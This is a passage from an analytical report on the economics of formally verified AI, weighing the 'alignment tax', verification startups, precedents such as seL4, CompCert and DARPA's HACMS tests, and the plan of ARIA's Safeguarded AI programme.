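- OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, according to Epoch AI.

Even the slowest of these rates matches the niche company's assumed 100% growth, so the company would never catch up at that pace. It would have to more than double its revenue every year for many years, while selling to utilities and aircraft makers whose approval processes are slow.

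Frontier spending can't quadruple every year indefinitely, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers have grown their capacity faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only about as fast as the world builds new capacity.

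That rate is also uncertain. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If C grew at 84% a year, the niche company would need 36 years, and by then the tax would be far larger than the world economy. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected capital spending of $770bn in 2026 and over $1tn in 2027, which is growth of about 30% if the 2027 figure is close to $1tn. At 30%, the company would need seven years and the tax would reach about $12bn, which is a large but imaginable sum for a niche company.

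Falling revenue growth could cause such a slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6bn in the second and $16.8bn in the third, but warns that the company could struggle to meet its spending commitments if growth slows further. Those commitments also make a sudden stop less likely, because much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Mint puts the total at about $895bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

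### What verification companies have to spend

Investors have become keen on proofs. Several companies that sell them, or plan to, have raised money recently:

- Harmonic makes an AI agent that can check C programs and chip designs, which chip makers including Nvidia are testing. It has raised $295m, according to Inc. Russia.
- Axiom wants to check code written by AI. It raised $64m in 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reports a further $200m at a valuation of $1.6bn.
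- &Truth is building tools that check code in many programming languages. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports its first round.
- Pramaana Labs (2026) announced $27m to translate tax law, clinical protocols and financial rules into a formal language, so that its system can prove an answer or refuse to give one.
- Lanyon AI raised $10.6m and is starting with aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy.
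- Sequent, a London startup that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised $2.2m, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

These sums add up to about $670m, which is what Anthropic spent on computing in roughly six days of the third quarter. They are also investments, so they reflect expected earnings rather than current revenue (R). Axiom and Harmonic are the two best-funded companies on this list. Axiom had no revenue when it raised money in early 2026, according to Sacra. Harmonic disclosed neither its revenue nor its number of users, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Robinhood CEO-Backed Harmonic Becomes Unicorn on Series C*.

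Most of this money is going into software and mathematics, where demand comes partly from the frontier firms' own success, because verification companies have more to check when frontier models sell well. Axiom expects to profit from the large volume of AI-written code, much of which comes from frontier models. An adviser to Pramaana Labs describes its product as something to plug into existing AI systems.

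Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops AI for aircraft, is closer to the original idea of regulated control. The aircraft maker Destinus agreed to buy it for 180m Swiss francs, or about $225m, in cash and stock, according to Tech.eu's *UAV Destinus acquires Daedalean in $225M deal to boost AI capabilities* (2025). Anthropic spends that much on computing in a little over two days. The sale price gives some idea of the market's scale, but it is a poor substitute for sales figures because it reflects expected profits and the value of the staff and technology, and the price of one company isn't enough to estimate the value of the whole market.

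Suppose the alignment tax is 10% of computing spending and a niche company reinvests a fifth of its revenue to cover it. A tax based on OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would be $500m a year, which would require annual sales of $2.5bn. A tax based on Anthropic's whole computing bill at its latest rate would require annual sales of almost $20bn, nearly twice the $10bn in revenue that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026.

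A verified controller could be worth far more to society than to its vendor. Suppose better grid control saved a country $1bn a year in fuel and avoided blackouts. Utilities and their customers would keep most of the savings, and the vendor might collect 5%, or $50m. If the vendor reinvested a fifth of that in research, it would spend $10m, or 1% of the savings. These numbers are assumptions, and replacing them would require the measured savings from a working controller and its contract price.

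A government that cared about the full $1bn might reasonably spend more on verified AI than the vendor could. But the money would come from taxpayers, and the product's success in its niche would only be an argument for spending it.

### Aiming at a fixed level instead of the frontier

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, even as the frontier gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, while the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

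At those rates, a niche company could afford almost any fixed target if it waited. Suppose verification makes a model 100 times as expensive to run. If both the model and the verification get cheaper at the slow end of the range, then in about two years the verified version will cost what the unverified one costs today. At the fast end, this would take about eight months. But the unverified version would get cheaper at the same rate, so the verified one would still be 100 times as expensive as its competitor.

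Development is also cheaper for followers. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from publications and rumours, imitating a leading model's behaviour or training on its output. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141m and $216m on research computing in recent 12-month periods, compared with OpenAI's $5bn. Some of that saving may depend on using the leaders' models, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

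A verification company might not have to train a general-purpose model. It could start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the frontier by only about four months since January 2026. If the company took a year to make one verifiable, its product would be about 16 months behind the frontier, and it would have avoided most of C.

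Such a product, if it could exist, would appeal to buyers whose needs stay the same, such as a tax office that wants correct answers to the same kind of question every year. It would appeal much less to programmers who give each new model harder work than the last. Cheap general capability also doesn't remove a limit, because a downloaded model doesn't come with a specification.

### If the tax shrinks

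Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI risk, argues that the safety tax probably shrinks as a technology matures. The formula can include this by letting k fall. If frontier costs grow by 150% a year and the tax rate stays constant, the niche company never catches up. If the rate halves every year, the tax grows by only 25% a year, and the company can pay it after 6.4 years.

Some evidence suggests that proofs are getting cheaper about that quickly, or faster. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. Assuming a specialist costs $20,000 a month, the earlier job cost $300,000, more than 600 times as much. We can't infer the average saving from one striking example, and tools often do best on problems that people have already studied closely.

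Cheaper proofs also don't make a product safe in every way a buyer cares about. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects through its own tests. He has a commercial interest in testing, but his account is consistent with the fact that a proof covers only what its specification states. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. If verification remains expensive because people have to check the specifications, k will fall more slowly than the price of a proof.

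A shrinking tax would make verified AI more competitive, but it would weaken the case for using niche revenue to pay the tax. In the 6.4-year example, k falls to about an eightieth of its starting value, which would take it from 20% to about 0.25%. A frontier firm could easily pay that, and would have good reason to if customers wanted the guarantee. Niche revenue matters most while the tax is too high for frontier firms to pay willingly, but that is also when the niche company can least afford it.

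A niche company could still help bring k down by working on the problem early. &Truth, for instance, plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software, according to Kim.

### Paying only for the critical tasks

Another reply is that a very high tax is bearable if it applies to very few tasks. Most of what an AI system does is harmless enough that it needs only light checking. A developer could reserve an expensive, carefully checked agent for actions such as moving a company's main database or changing how the next frontier model trains. Businesses already do this when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request.

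If a fraction f of the work costs m times as much, the total cost rises by a factor of 1 + f × (m − 1). A 100-fold cost on 0.1% of the work therefore raises the total by only about 10%, but the same cost on 1% of the work nearly doubles it. Even the 10% increase is as large as the alignment tax that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive.

A bank might pay 10% more to know that its AI system couldn't empty an account, while a firm that uses AI to write advertisements would not. A supplier could charge only the customers who want the extra protection, as long as it doesn't have to build a separate model for them. If it does, it has to pay for training the whole model, so it would owe the $2bn in the earlier illustration even if the verified model handled only one task in a thousand.

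The system also has to recognise critical tasks in advance. A change to one line of code may look routine and still create a vulnerability in a company's security, and a series of steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. A cautious supplier can send more tasks to the expensive agent, but this raises f and therefore the total cost. Designing the work so that only a few narrow routes lead to anything dangerous would probably be more reliable than asking a model to judge each task.

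For a niche company, this is a much better opportunity than trying to replace frontier models. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026 was $81bn, according to Khaleej Times. In a market of that size, a company that supplied the expensive agent for 0.1% of the work at 100 times the usual price would take in about $8bn a year. But its agent would have to do those tasks, which are often among the hardest, with a guarantee. Where no such agent exists, even with selective use the ceiling still applies to the tasks that matter most. The expensive agent could also be an ordinary frontier model with many layers of checking and no proof, which its maker could sell without the niche company's help.

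### Who can afford the tax most easily

If the tax is a fixed cost, it favours large developers. A $500m research programme would cost Anthropic about 1.5% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but it would cost a company with $100m in yearly sales five years of revenue. A law that required every developer to pay such a cost would therefore hurt small developers most, including those already trying to build verified systems.

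The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. Three others, Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition, have each passed $500m a year, but none is a verification company. The two leaders could fund much research into verified AI if they chose to. Anthropic alone had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, before it raised another $81bn by selling shares to the public.

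AI companies that could pay the alignment tax may still choose not to. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% for the third quarter, or about $1.8bn. A tax of 10% on its computing bill would have used up more than half of that profit. In thezvi's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic and OpenAI have been overtaking each other, so neither has the comfortable lead that would let it afford to spend more on safety.

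Some investors think the tax is a misleading way to look at safety. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, argues that safety creates the trust that markets depend on. His examples are air travel and cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300bn industry that makes the internet economy possible. He has a financial interest in this view, because his Safe AI Fund invests in companies that sell AI safety products. He concedes that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

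Ralston is probably right that companies can make money from AI safety, and cybersecurity suggests they could make a lot. But a security company, like the maker of a grid tool for language models, makes other firms' products more useful. The investments of Ralston's fund include insurance standards for AI agents and proof of where a computer is running an AI model, which would also support existing suppliers.

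### Where the specialists go

Working in a niche also trains people, and the skill that carries over best is proof engineering, which means writing specifications and proofs that a machine can check. A proof engineer can help verify a chip, an aircraft's software or code from a frontier model, and can design the proof-checking tasks that an AI lab uses in reinforcement learning.

Control theory is useful for robots, runtime monitors and anything else that has to stay stable in the physical world. But its methods don't apply directly to chatbots, so a control engineer at a frontier AI lab would have to learn new skills for most of the work.

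To compete with general-purpose models, a niche company would most need skill in large-scale training, and it learns very little about that from its own work. The certificates for control tasks in the 2026 verification competition used networks with a few thousand parameters. People who train networks that small don't learn how to keep thousands of processors busy for months, or what to do when a very expensive training run starts to go wrong. The company would have to hire people who know how, and even ARIA, with public money to offer, had difficulty finding a machine-learning team for its verified-AI programme.

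Specialists in formal methods, the study of proofs about software and hardware, who have changed jobs recently have mostly gone to startups. Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore co-founded &Truth in early 2026, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. A university researcher who helped build the tool that verified Signal's protocol joined them in August. Lanyon AI's founders also came from a university, Princeton.

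At least one person has moved from frontier AI to verification. Sanjay Ganapathy, a co-founder of Pramaana Labs, worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, where he built the system that lets them use tools. Niche companies lack that kind of experience. However, Pramaana aims to prove answers in tax, law and medicine, and doesn't claim to be building a rival to Gemini.

A defence company bought Daedalean, including its whole engineering team. The team's experience in making AI dependable in aircraft is valuable to such a company. Daedalean will continue to work on civil aviation, but ASDNews (2025) reports that it will also speed up military projects, including navigation without satellite signals and guidance for interceptors.

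These cases don't show which way most specialists are moving. Startups announce their founders, but frontier firms rarely announce ordinary hires, so press reports would miss many moves to those firms. A count of departures from verification companies and university groups would be much better evidence.

Comparing pay would require data on salaries and share grants for the same specialists at both kinds of employer. Revenue per employee is only an indirect guide to what each can offer. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6m per employee over the previous 12 months. It could pay 50 proof engineers $2m a year each for about what it spends on computing in a day. The same payroll would use up &Truth's $70m in about eight months.

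A startup can offer shares that might multiply in value and the chance to work on verification full time. For some researchers, that will outweigh higher pay elsewhere. But if a frontier firm decides that proofs are important to its next product, it can probably outbid any verification company for the people it wants, including those the company has paid to train.

Automated research could make such contests less important, because proofs would need fewer people. Suppose a verification project takes 15 months of specialist work, five to write and check the specification and ten to prove that the system meets it. If AI does the proving with almost no specialist time, the same specialists can complete three times as many projects. The ability to tell whether a specification leaves something out then becomes more valuable, and skill at writing proofs less so. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding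 that only 56% of the specifications a frontier model wrote passed an audit.

This helps small companies with a few excellent people and little money, but it also helps frontier firms, which are already spending heavily on automation. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the bill by about 4,000. If models also learn to write sound specifications, a niche company's expertise will no longer be scarce, and its progress will depend mainly on how much computing it can afford.

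## Specialised technologies that did and did not reach the general market

Verified AI is too new to have a record in the general market, so this section looks at older technologies and companies that started in a niche. The cases are hand-picked, some because they resemble verified AI and others because they are famous successes, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Products, techniques, money and people can all move from a niche to the general market without the safety guarantee that the niche's customers paid for.

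### Verified software

The closest precedent is software with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a mistake there can make the whole system fail. A microkernel limits that control to a few basic functions, such as passing messages between programs and keeping their memory separate. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

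*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the seL4 kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and that no malformed request from a program can subvert it. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembler code and the hardware were correct. It also left out the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, and took about two person-years to design and write. The proof had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries.

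The last stage of the proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a version for another processor had already found.

The kernel was also fast. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival microkernel that used hand-written assembler for that step. The proof did not yet cover this fast version in 2009, but the team later verified one that took 227 cycles, about 10% more than the rival. The seL4 Foundation's *History* says that seL4 eventually overtook the other kernels in its family.

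Whether seL4's proof was expensive depends on the alternative. Klein and colleagues estimated that building a similar kernel and proving it correct would take eight person-years the second time, twice their estimate for the same kernel with no assurance. But a customer who needs high assurance has to pay for it one way or another, and the industry's rule of thumb for one strict security certification was $10,000 per line, or $87m for seL4. Even at $500,000 per person-year, eight person-years would cost $4m. The two figures probably don't cover the same work, since certification involves outside evaluators and extensive paperwork. Still, the alignment tax here looks negative for buyers who must have strong evidence and about 100% for everyone else.

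### The attack on the helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested how well such proofs protected against skilled attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the agency's high-assurance cyber-military systems programme, which began by giving professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

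Researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers had another six weeks and full access to the new source code but failed to get in.

The next test included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. On each aircraft, seL4 divided the computer that handled communications and flight plans into two compartments. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and ordinary unverified software. This time the hackers started with full administrator control of the Linux compartment, but they could not break out of it or disrupt either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight, which destroyed its camera software but left the flight controls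 working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last phase, researchers added a verified geofence, a form of runtime assurance that overrides any other software that would take the helicopter outside a permitted area. Even malware loaded by a maintenance worker could not make the helicopter leave that area.

These results are impressive, and they are better evidence than a company's own tests would be, because the attackers had the source code and wanted to succeed. But they cover only the kinds of attack that the programme allowed. The programme excluded physical tampering and assumed that the hardware was correct, and no proof could stop somebody from jamming the radio signal.

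Fisher and colleagues also hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, that companies would develop the skills to supply them, and that the same companies would then use those skills on civilian products. This is very close to the niche hypothesis. But their examples of civilian products were insulin pumps and pacemakers, which belong to another safety-critical niche and have very different buyers from ordinary software.

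The seL4 kernel did reach civilian users. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the Chinese company NIO has used the kernel in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system for air traffic controllers and a Swiss startup's project to protect data centres. The proof covers the kernel in these products but not the software that runs on top of it. A car's navigation program can still be faulty, and the kernel only stops it from interfering with programs it has no permission to reach.

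A verified system can also lose part of its guarantee when it moves from a niche to the general market. According to Heiser, seL4's proof still applies only when it runs on a single processor core, and most modern computers have several. A version with better support for mixing urgent and less urgent tasks should get its proof in 2027. Customers who need multiple cores or this better support now have to use a configuration that the proof doesn't fully cover.

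### A verified compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, so a bug in it can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, which comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The compiler, its specification and its proof came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years.

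Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, the standard free compiler, at its second level of optimisation, and 7% slower than at the first. They ran more than twice as fast as those compiled with GCC's optimisations turned off. Some makers of safety-critical software do turn them off, so that engineers can check the compiled code by hand, and CompCert would make their programs faster. But it would slow down an ordinary business's programs. A data-centre operator whose programs all took 12% longer would need about 12% more servers, and would gain little, because testing a finished program also tests what the compiler did to it.

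CompCert's proof appears to have worked. Fisher and colleagues recount a study in which John Regehr's team tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover or in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. The team then used about six years of processor time looking for wrong code from CompCert and found none.

Adoption of CompCert has been slow even in aviation, the industry for which Leroy designed it. According to the CompCert website, an avionics computer for ATR's regional aircraft became the first whose makers could count the use of the compiler towards certification in March 2026, 18 years after the first public release. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful Qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests that engineers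 would otherwise run on the compiled program. AbsInt (2025), which sells CompCert, claims that the compiled code runs at a speed comparable to that of code compiled at GCC's first level of optimisation, but there is no sign that CompCert is about to overtake GCC's faster settings.

Even the makers of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, did not switch to a verified compiler. GCC was enough for them because a separate checker proves that the compiled code means the same as the C code. If the same approach works for AI, customers will keep their frontier model and buy only the checker.

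### Why verified software stayed a component

People have built verified versions of many kinds of software. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several of them:

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 490,000 | 13 | 227 cycles per message, against 206 for a rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 | 3 | 12% slower than GCC's second level |
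| FSCQ file system | 24,000 | under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple teaching system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 20,500 | 1 | less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 | 0.5 | 24% overhead on ten popular websites |

Only seL4 and CompCert were more than research prototypes. The others were often slower than their competitors or lacked features, and few people would choose a verified browser that couldn't run their bank's website.

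Size is part of the reason. Heiser says that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, and that a mainstream kernel is about a thousand times as large as a microkernel. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. If a mainstream kernel's specification were also a thousand times as long, its proof would take a million times as much work, or 11 million person-years. Dividing the kernel into a thousand independent modules would reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but real modules depend on one another, so the true figure would be higher. AI-written proofs may lower these numbers a great deal, though somebody still has to write the specification.

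Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues added a simple function to seL4, programming it took a day and the proof took less than a week. Another addition changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took a person-year, 17% of the original effort. A team can accept that work for a small kernel that rarely changes, but the developers of a general-purpose system constantly add features and support for new devices.

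Buyers in the general market also want the things a microkernel leaves out. It has no file system and no device drivers, so somebody has to write them or borrow them from elsewhere. Heiser admits that designing a good system on seL4 takes rare expertise, and that most successful users worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. NIO describes a continuing shortage of developers with the right experience. Newer systems such as Heiser's own LionsOS supply many of the missing parts, and can run Linux drivers in a sealed compartment when nobody has written a new one. So Linux has ended up as a part inside verified systems. (There is also a general-purpose operating system that runs on seL4, called Sculpt OS, but the proof covers only the kernel beneath it.)

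In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 argues that researchers, more than the market, created the remaining obstacles, which include a history of promising too much. Kry10 sells a system based on seL4, so he has a commercial interest, but Heiser's account of how hard seL4 was to use supports his view.

The verification technique has reached a mass-market company, though in a weaker form. Facebook built a tool called Infer that analyses its programmers' changes before they become part of the app. It can check a change in under ten minutes, which is fast enough for everyday work, but it rules out only two common kinds of error, while seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does. Fisher and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which the methods that scale to large programs give the weakest guarantees.

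When seL4's original team dispersed in 2021, some members stayed at the university, some founded the verification company Proofcraft and others joined Kry10, so their skills largely remained in the same field. Much of seL4's funding still comes from governments. Heiser credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, DARPA and a German cybersecurity agency with supporting the current proofs. seL4 is one of the world's most successful verified products, yet it still relies on public funding for its proofs, so its niche is unlikely to have produced a surplus that could pay for verified general-purpose AI.

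### Specialised AI models and general ones

Verified controllers also face possible competition from general-purpose models that learn to do their job. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on a mixture of financial and general text. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released the same month, did better on several financial tests. Both models are now obsolete, so newer comparisons are more informative, and many of these are in medicine.

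The cleanest comparison is between a specialised model and the general model it was made from, because the two differ in little except the extra training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made such comparisons using multiple-choice questions about biomedical research articles. Each model had the full article, and the main score counted only answers that selected exactly the right options. Google's MedGemma did about as well as Gemma 3, the general model behind it, and in several other pairs the general model was ahead. The researchers had expected the specialised models to win.

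MedGemma did better in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), averaging 78.5% across a range of psychiatric tasks, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%). It did best at classifying cases and recalling medical knowledge. It was weaker on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on drawing up management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reached about 96%. A hospital that wanted to run a small model on its own computers might well choose MedGemma, but its advantage was lower running costs, and the largest models were better at the broader tasks.

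The best recent result for specialists comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). Practising American doctors compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which tool had written them. They rated a specialised clinical tool, OE, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five of the qualities they judged:

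- accuracy
- clinical usefulness
- quality of sources
- ease of verification
- completeness

This is strong evidence that a specialist can still beat frontier models, since the questions were real and the judges were experts. However, another recent study found that general tools did better than specialised ones, including OE, on several clinical measures. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool for different things, so the results could depend on which questions were chosen. The ratings also compare complete products, so they don't show whether OE had a better model or a better way of finding and presenting sources. A frontier firm could copy a better way of handling sources fairly easily.

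The same study found that general-purpose models were poor judges of the answers. The models' rankings often differed from the doctors', and the models were too confident in their rankings. Comparisons in which one AI model grades another's work therefore deserve some suspicion.

There is less evidence from daily practice. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted that there was no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in real clinical work. Doctors' ratings of written answers provide some of the missing evidence, but they don't measure what happens to patients.

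*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that a little further training often changed how general and specialist models compared on medical images, so a hospital's choice between them can depend on whether it will train the model further. General models were a reasonable alternative for rare kinds of scan, on which specialist models were weaker. The paper suggests that developers may do better to build clinical agents on very large general models than on smaller medical ones. It also warns that the test images may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

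None of these specialised models comes with a proof. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports the nearest thing to a safety advantage. ChatDoctor, a medically trained model, gave more consistent answers than general models when the wording of a question changed slightly, and it expressed uncertainty more readily. Both behaviours are useful in a hospital, but they were observed on a set of prompts and are not guaranteed on others.

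With MedGemma, the technology moved from the general market into the niche. Google trained Gemma first and then adapted it to medicine, so every improvement in the general model gives the next medical version a better starting point. A company that makes only the medical version can benefit from these improvements, but so can its competitors.

A verified grid controller is better protected in its niche than a medical chatbot, because a general-purpose model can't acquire a proof just by getting more capable.

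### Companies that moved money or skills

Nvidia's graphics chips were made mainly for video games but later reached a larger market. They were designed to do the same simple arithmetic on a huge number of pixels at once, which also suited them to training neural networks, where similar arithmetic is done on a huge number of parameters. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a major competition by a wide margin.

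In Nvidia's case, the product itself moved into the new market, and nearly everything the company had done to please its gaming customers was also useful to AI researchers. In the preference-overlap arithmetic, s was close to 1 for the performance that mattered. However, Nvidia had no formal guarantee to keep or lose in the move. The company also became enormously rich largely by selling chips to the firms that build frontier models, which helped all of them.

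DeepSeek is a better precedent for the idea that niche profits could pay for general AI. High-Flyer, a Chinese fund manager that used machine learning to trade shares, founded the company in 2023 and financed it. The trading models were of no use as chatbots, but DeepSeek benefited from High-Flyer's money, the processors it had bought for its own research, and the people who knew how to use them. Within two years DeepSeek had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, that scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the psychiatric comparison above.

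So a firm from a lucrative niche can build a competitive general-purpose model, but this would be much harder for a seller of grid controllers than for a trading firm. A successful trading firm can earn large profits with a small staff, and it can use a new model without the kind of certification an aircraft controller needs. DeepSeek also had lower development costs because it was a follower. Most importantly, its models carry no formal guarantee, so it had to pay only for capability.

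Mobileye comes closest to combining the two. The company supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, and in 2017 it published a formal model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of its rules sets the distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

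Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, all in metres per second squared. The car behind must keep a distance of about 79 metres. If it does, and both cars stay within the assumed limits, it can't run into the car in front. But if the road is wet and the car behind can brake at only 3, it needs about 119 metres, so the rule's 79 metres is not enough. The rule also assumes that the car has measured the distance correctly.

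In January 2026 Mobileye agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, a startup developing humanoid robots. Mobileye put the price at $900m, about $612m in cash and the rest in shares, and said it was aiming for series production in 2028. Mobileye is using resources from a regulated niche to enter a broader field, though a humanoid robot is still far from a general-purpose model.

The deal is weaker evidence of what a market would do than the price suggests. Calcalist's *Mobileye acquires Shashua's robotics startup for $900 million* reports that Amnon Shashua founded both companies and that Mentee had no reported revenue. He runs Mobileye and chairs Mentee, and he recused himself from the decision. SiliconANGLE's *Mobileye to acquire AI humanoid robotics startup Mentee Robotics in $900M deal* (2026) adds that the machine-learning researcher Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who helped develop Mobileye's safety model,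 also founded Mentee. The purchase therefore mainly shows that money could move between two companies that already shared some of their most important people.

Mobileye's formula for following distance won't help a robot carrying a hot pan past a child. Cars have a fairly small set of relevant movements, and traffic law already sets many of the rules for who must give way. In a kitchen, the robot's engineers would have to decide what counts as a safe distance from a person who may reach for the pan, and what the robot should do when stopping suddenly would spill it. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues know how to write rules of this kind, so their experience could carry over even though the driving rules don't. We won't know whether Mobileye will sell a robot with any formal guarantee until the product exists.

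## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme expected of narrow applications, and why it changed course

Safeguarded AI, the £59m programme run by the British research agency ARIA, is the nearest thing to a deliberate attempt to use a niche to prepare the way for verified AI. Nvidia, High-Flyer and Mobileye entered their niches for other reasons. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to put a verified system to work in one narrow domain. He expected it to persuade people rather than outsell general-purpose models, and hoped that its success would change how the leading developers built AI everywhere.

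### The plan in 2024

Dalrymple divided the programme into three strands, each of which had to answer an objection:

- **Scaffolding.** The objection was that nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world. The answer would be a tool that lets experts on power grids or epidemics write world models and specifications without being mathematicians, together with a proof checker.
- **Machine Learning.** The objection was that training an AI system to meet such a specification provably would not be economically competitive. The answer would be a learned controller, tested in simulation, with proven limits on the probability of harm and better performance and resilience than controllers without a proof.
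- **Applications.** The objection was that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. The answer would be an organisation that actually ran a verified system in production.

The programme was meant to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain that improved on the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's examples included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating radio capacity in mobile networks.

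The Machine Learning strand was supposed to show that the alignment tax could be negative, but only compared with other controllers for the same job.

Dalrymple also set out what an early application should look like:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today.
- Scientists already understand it, so the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts.
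- Its behaviour is predictable in principle and doesn't depend too heavily on tiny differences at the start.
- Buyers need a high level of trust, and the lack of it currently keeps AI out.
- The data are free of systemic bias, or the team has a plan to deal with it.
- Automated control at full scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- An existing method provides something to compare with.

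A power grid does well on nearly all of these criteria, but a general assistant fails at least two, because there is no settled science of what people do with advice and small differences in wording can change the result completely. The criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they select the domains where a proof is easiest, so even a complete success would not have shown whether anyone could write a world model for a less orderly domain.

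Under the plan, work on Scaffolding would be open source by default, the Applications teams would own what they built, and the Machine Learning work would stay secret inside a single British institution with strict security. A technique that makes AI provably follow any specification would also work for a harmful one, so Dalrymple wanted careful control over who got it. Secrecy was a safety measure, but it would also have stopped frontier firms from copying the techniques, which would have kept the gain to rivals (b in the first section's notation) low for a while.

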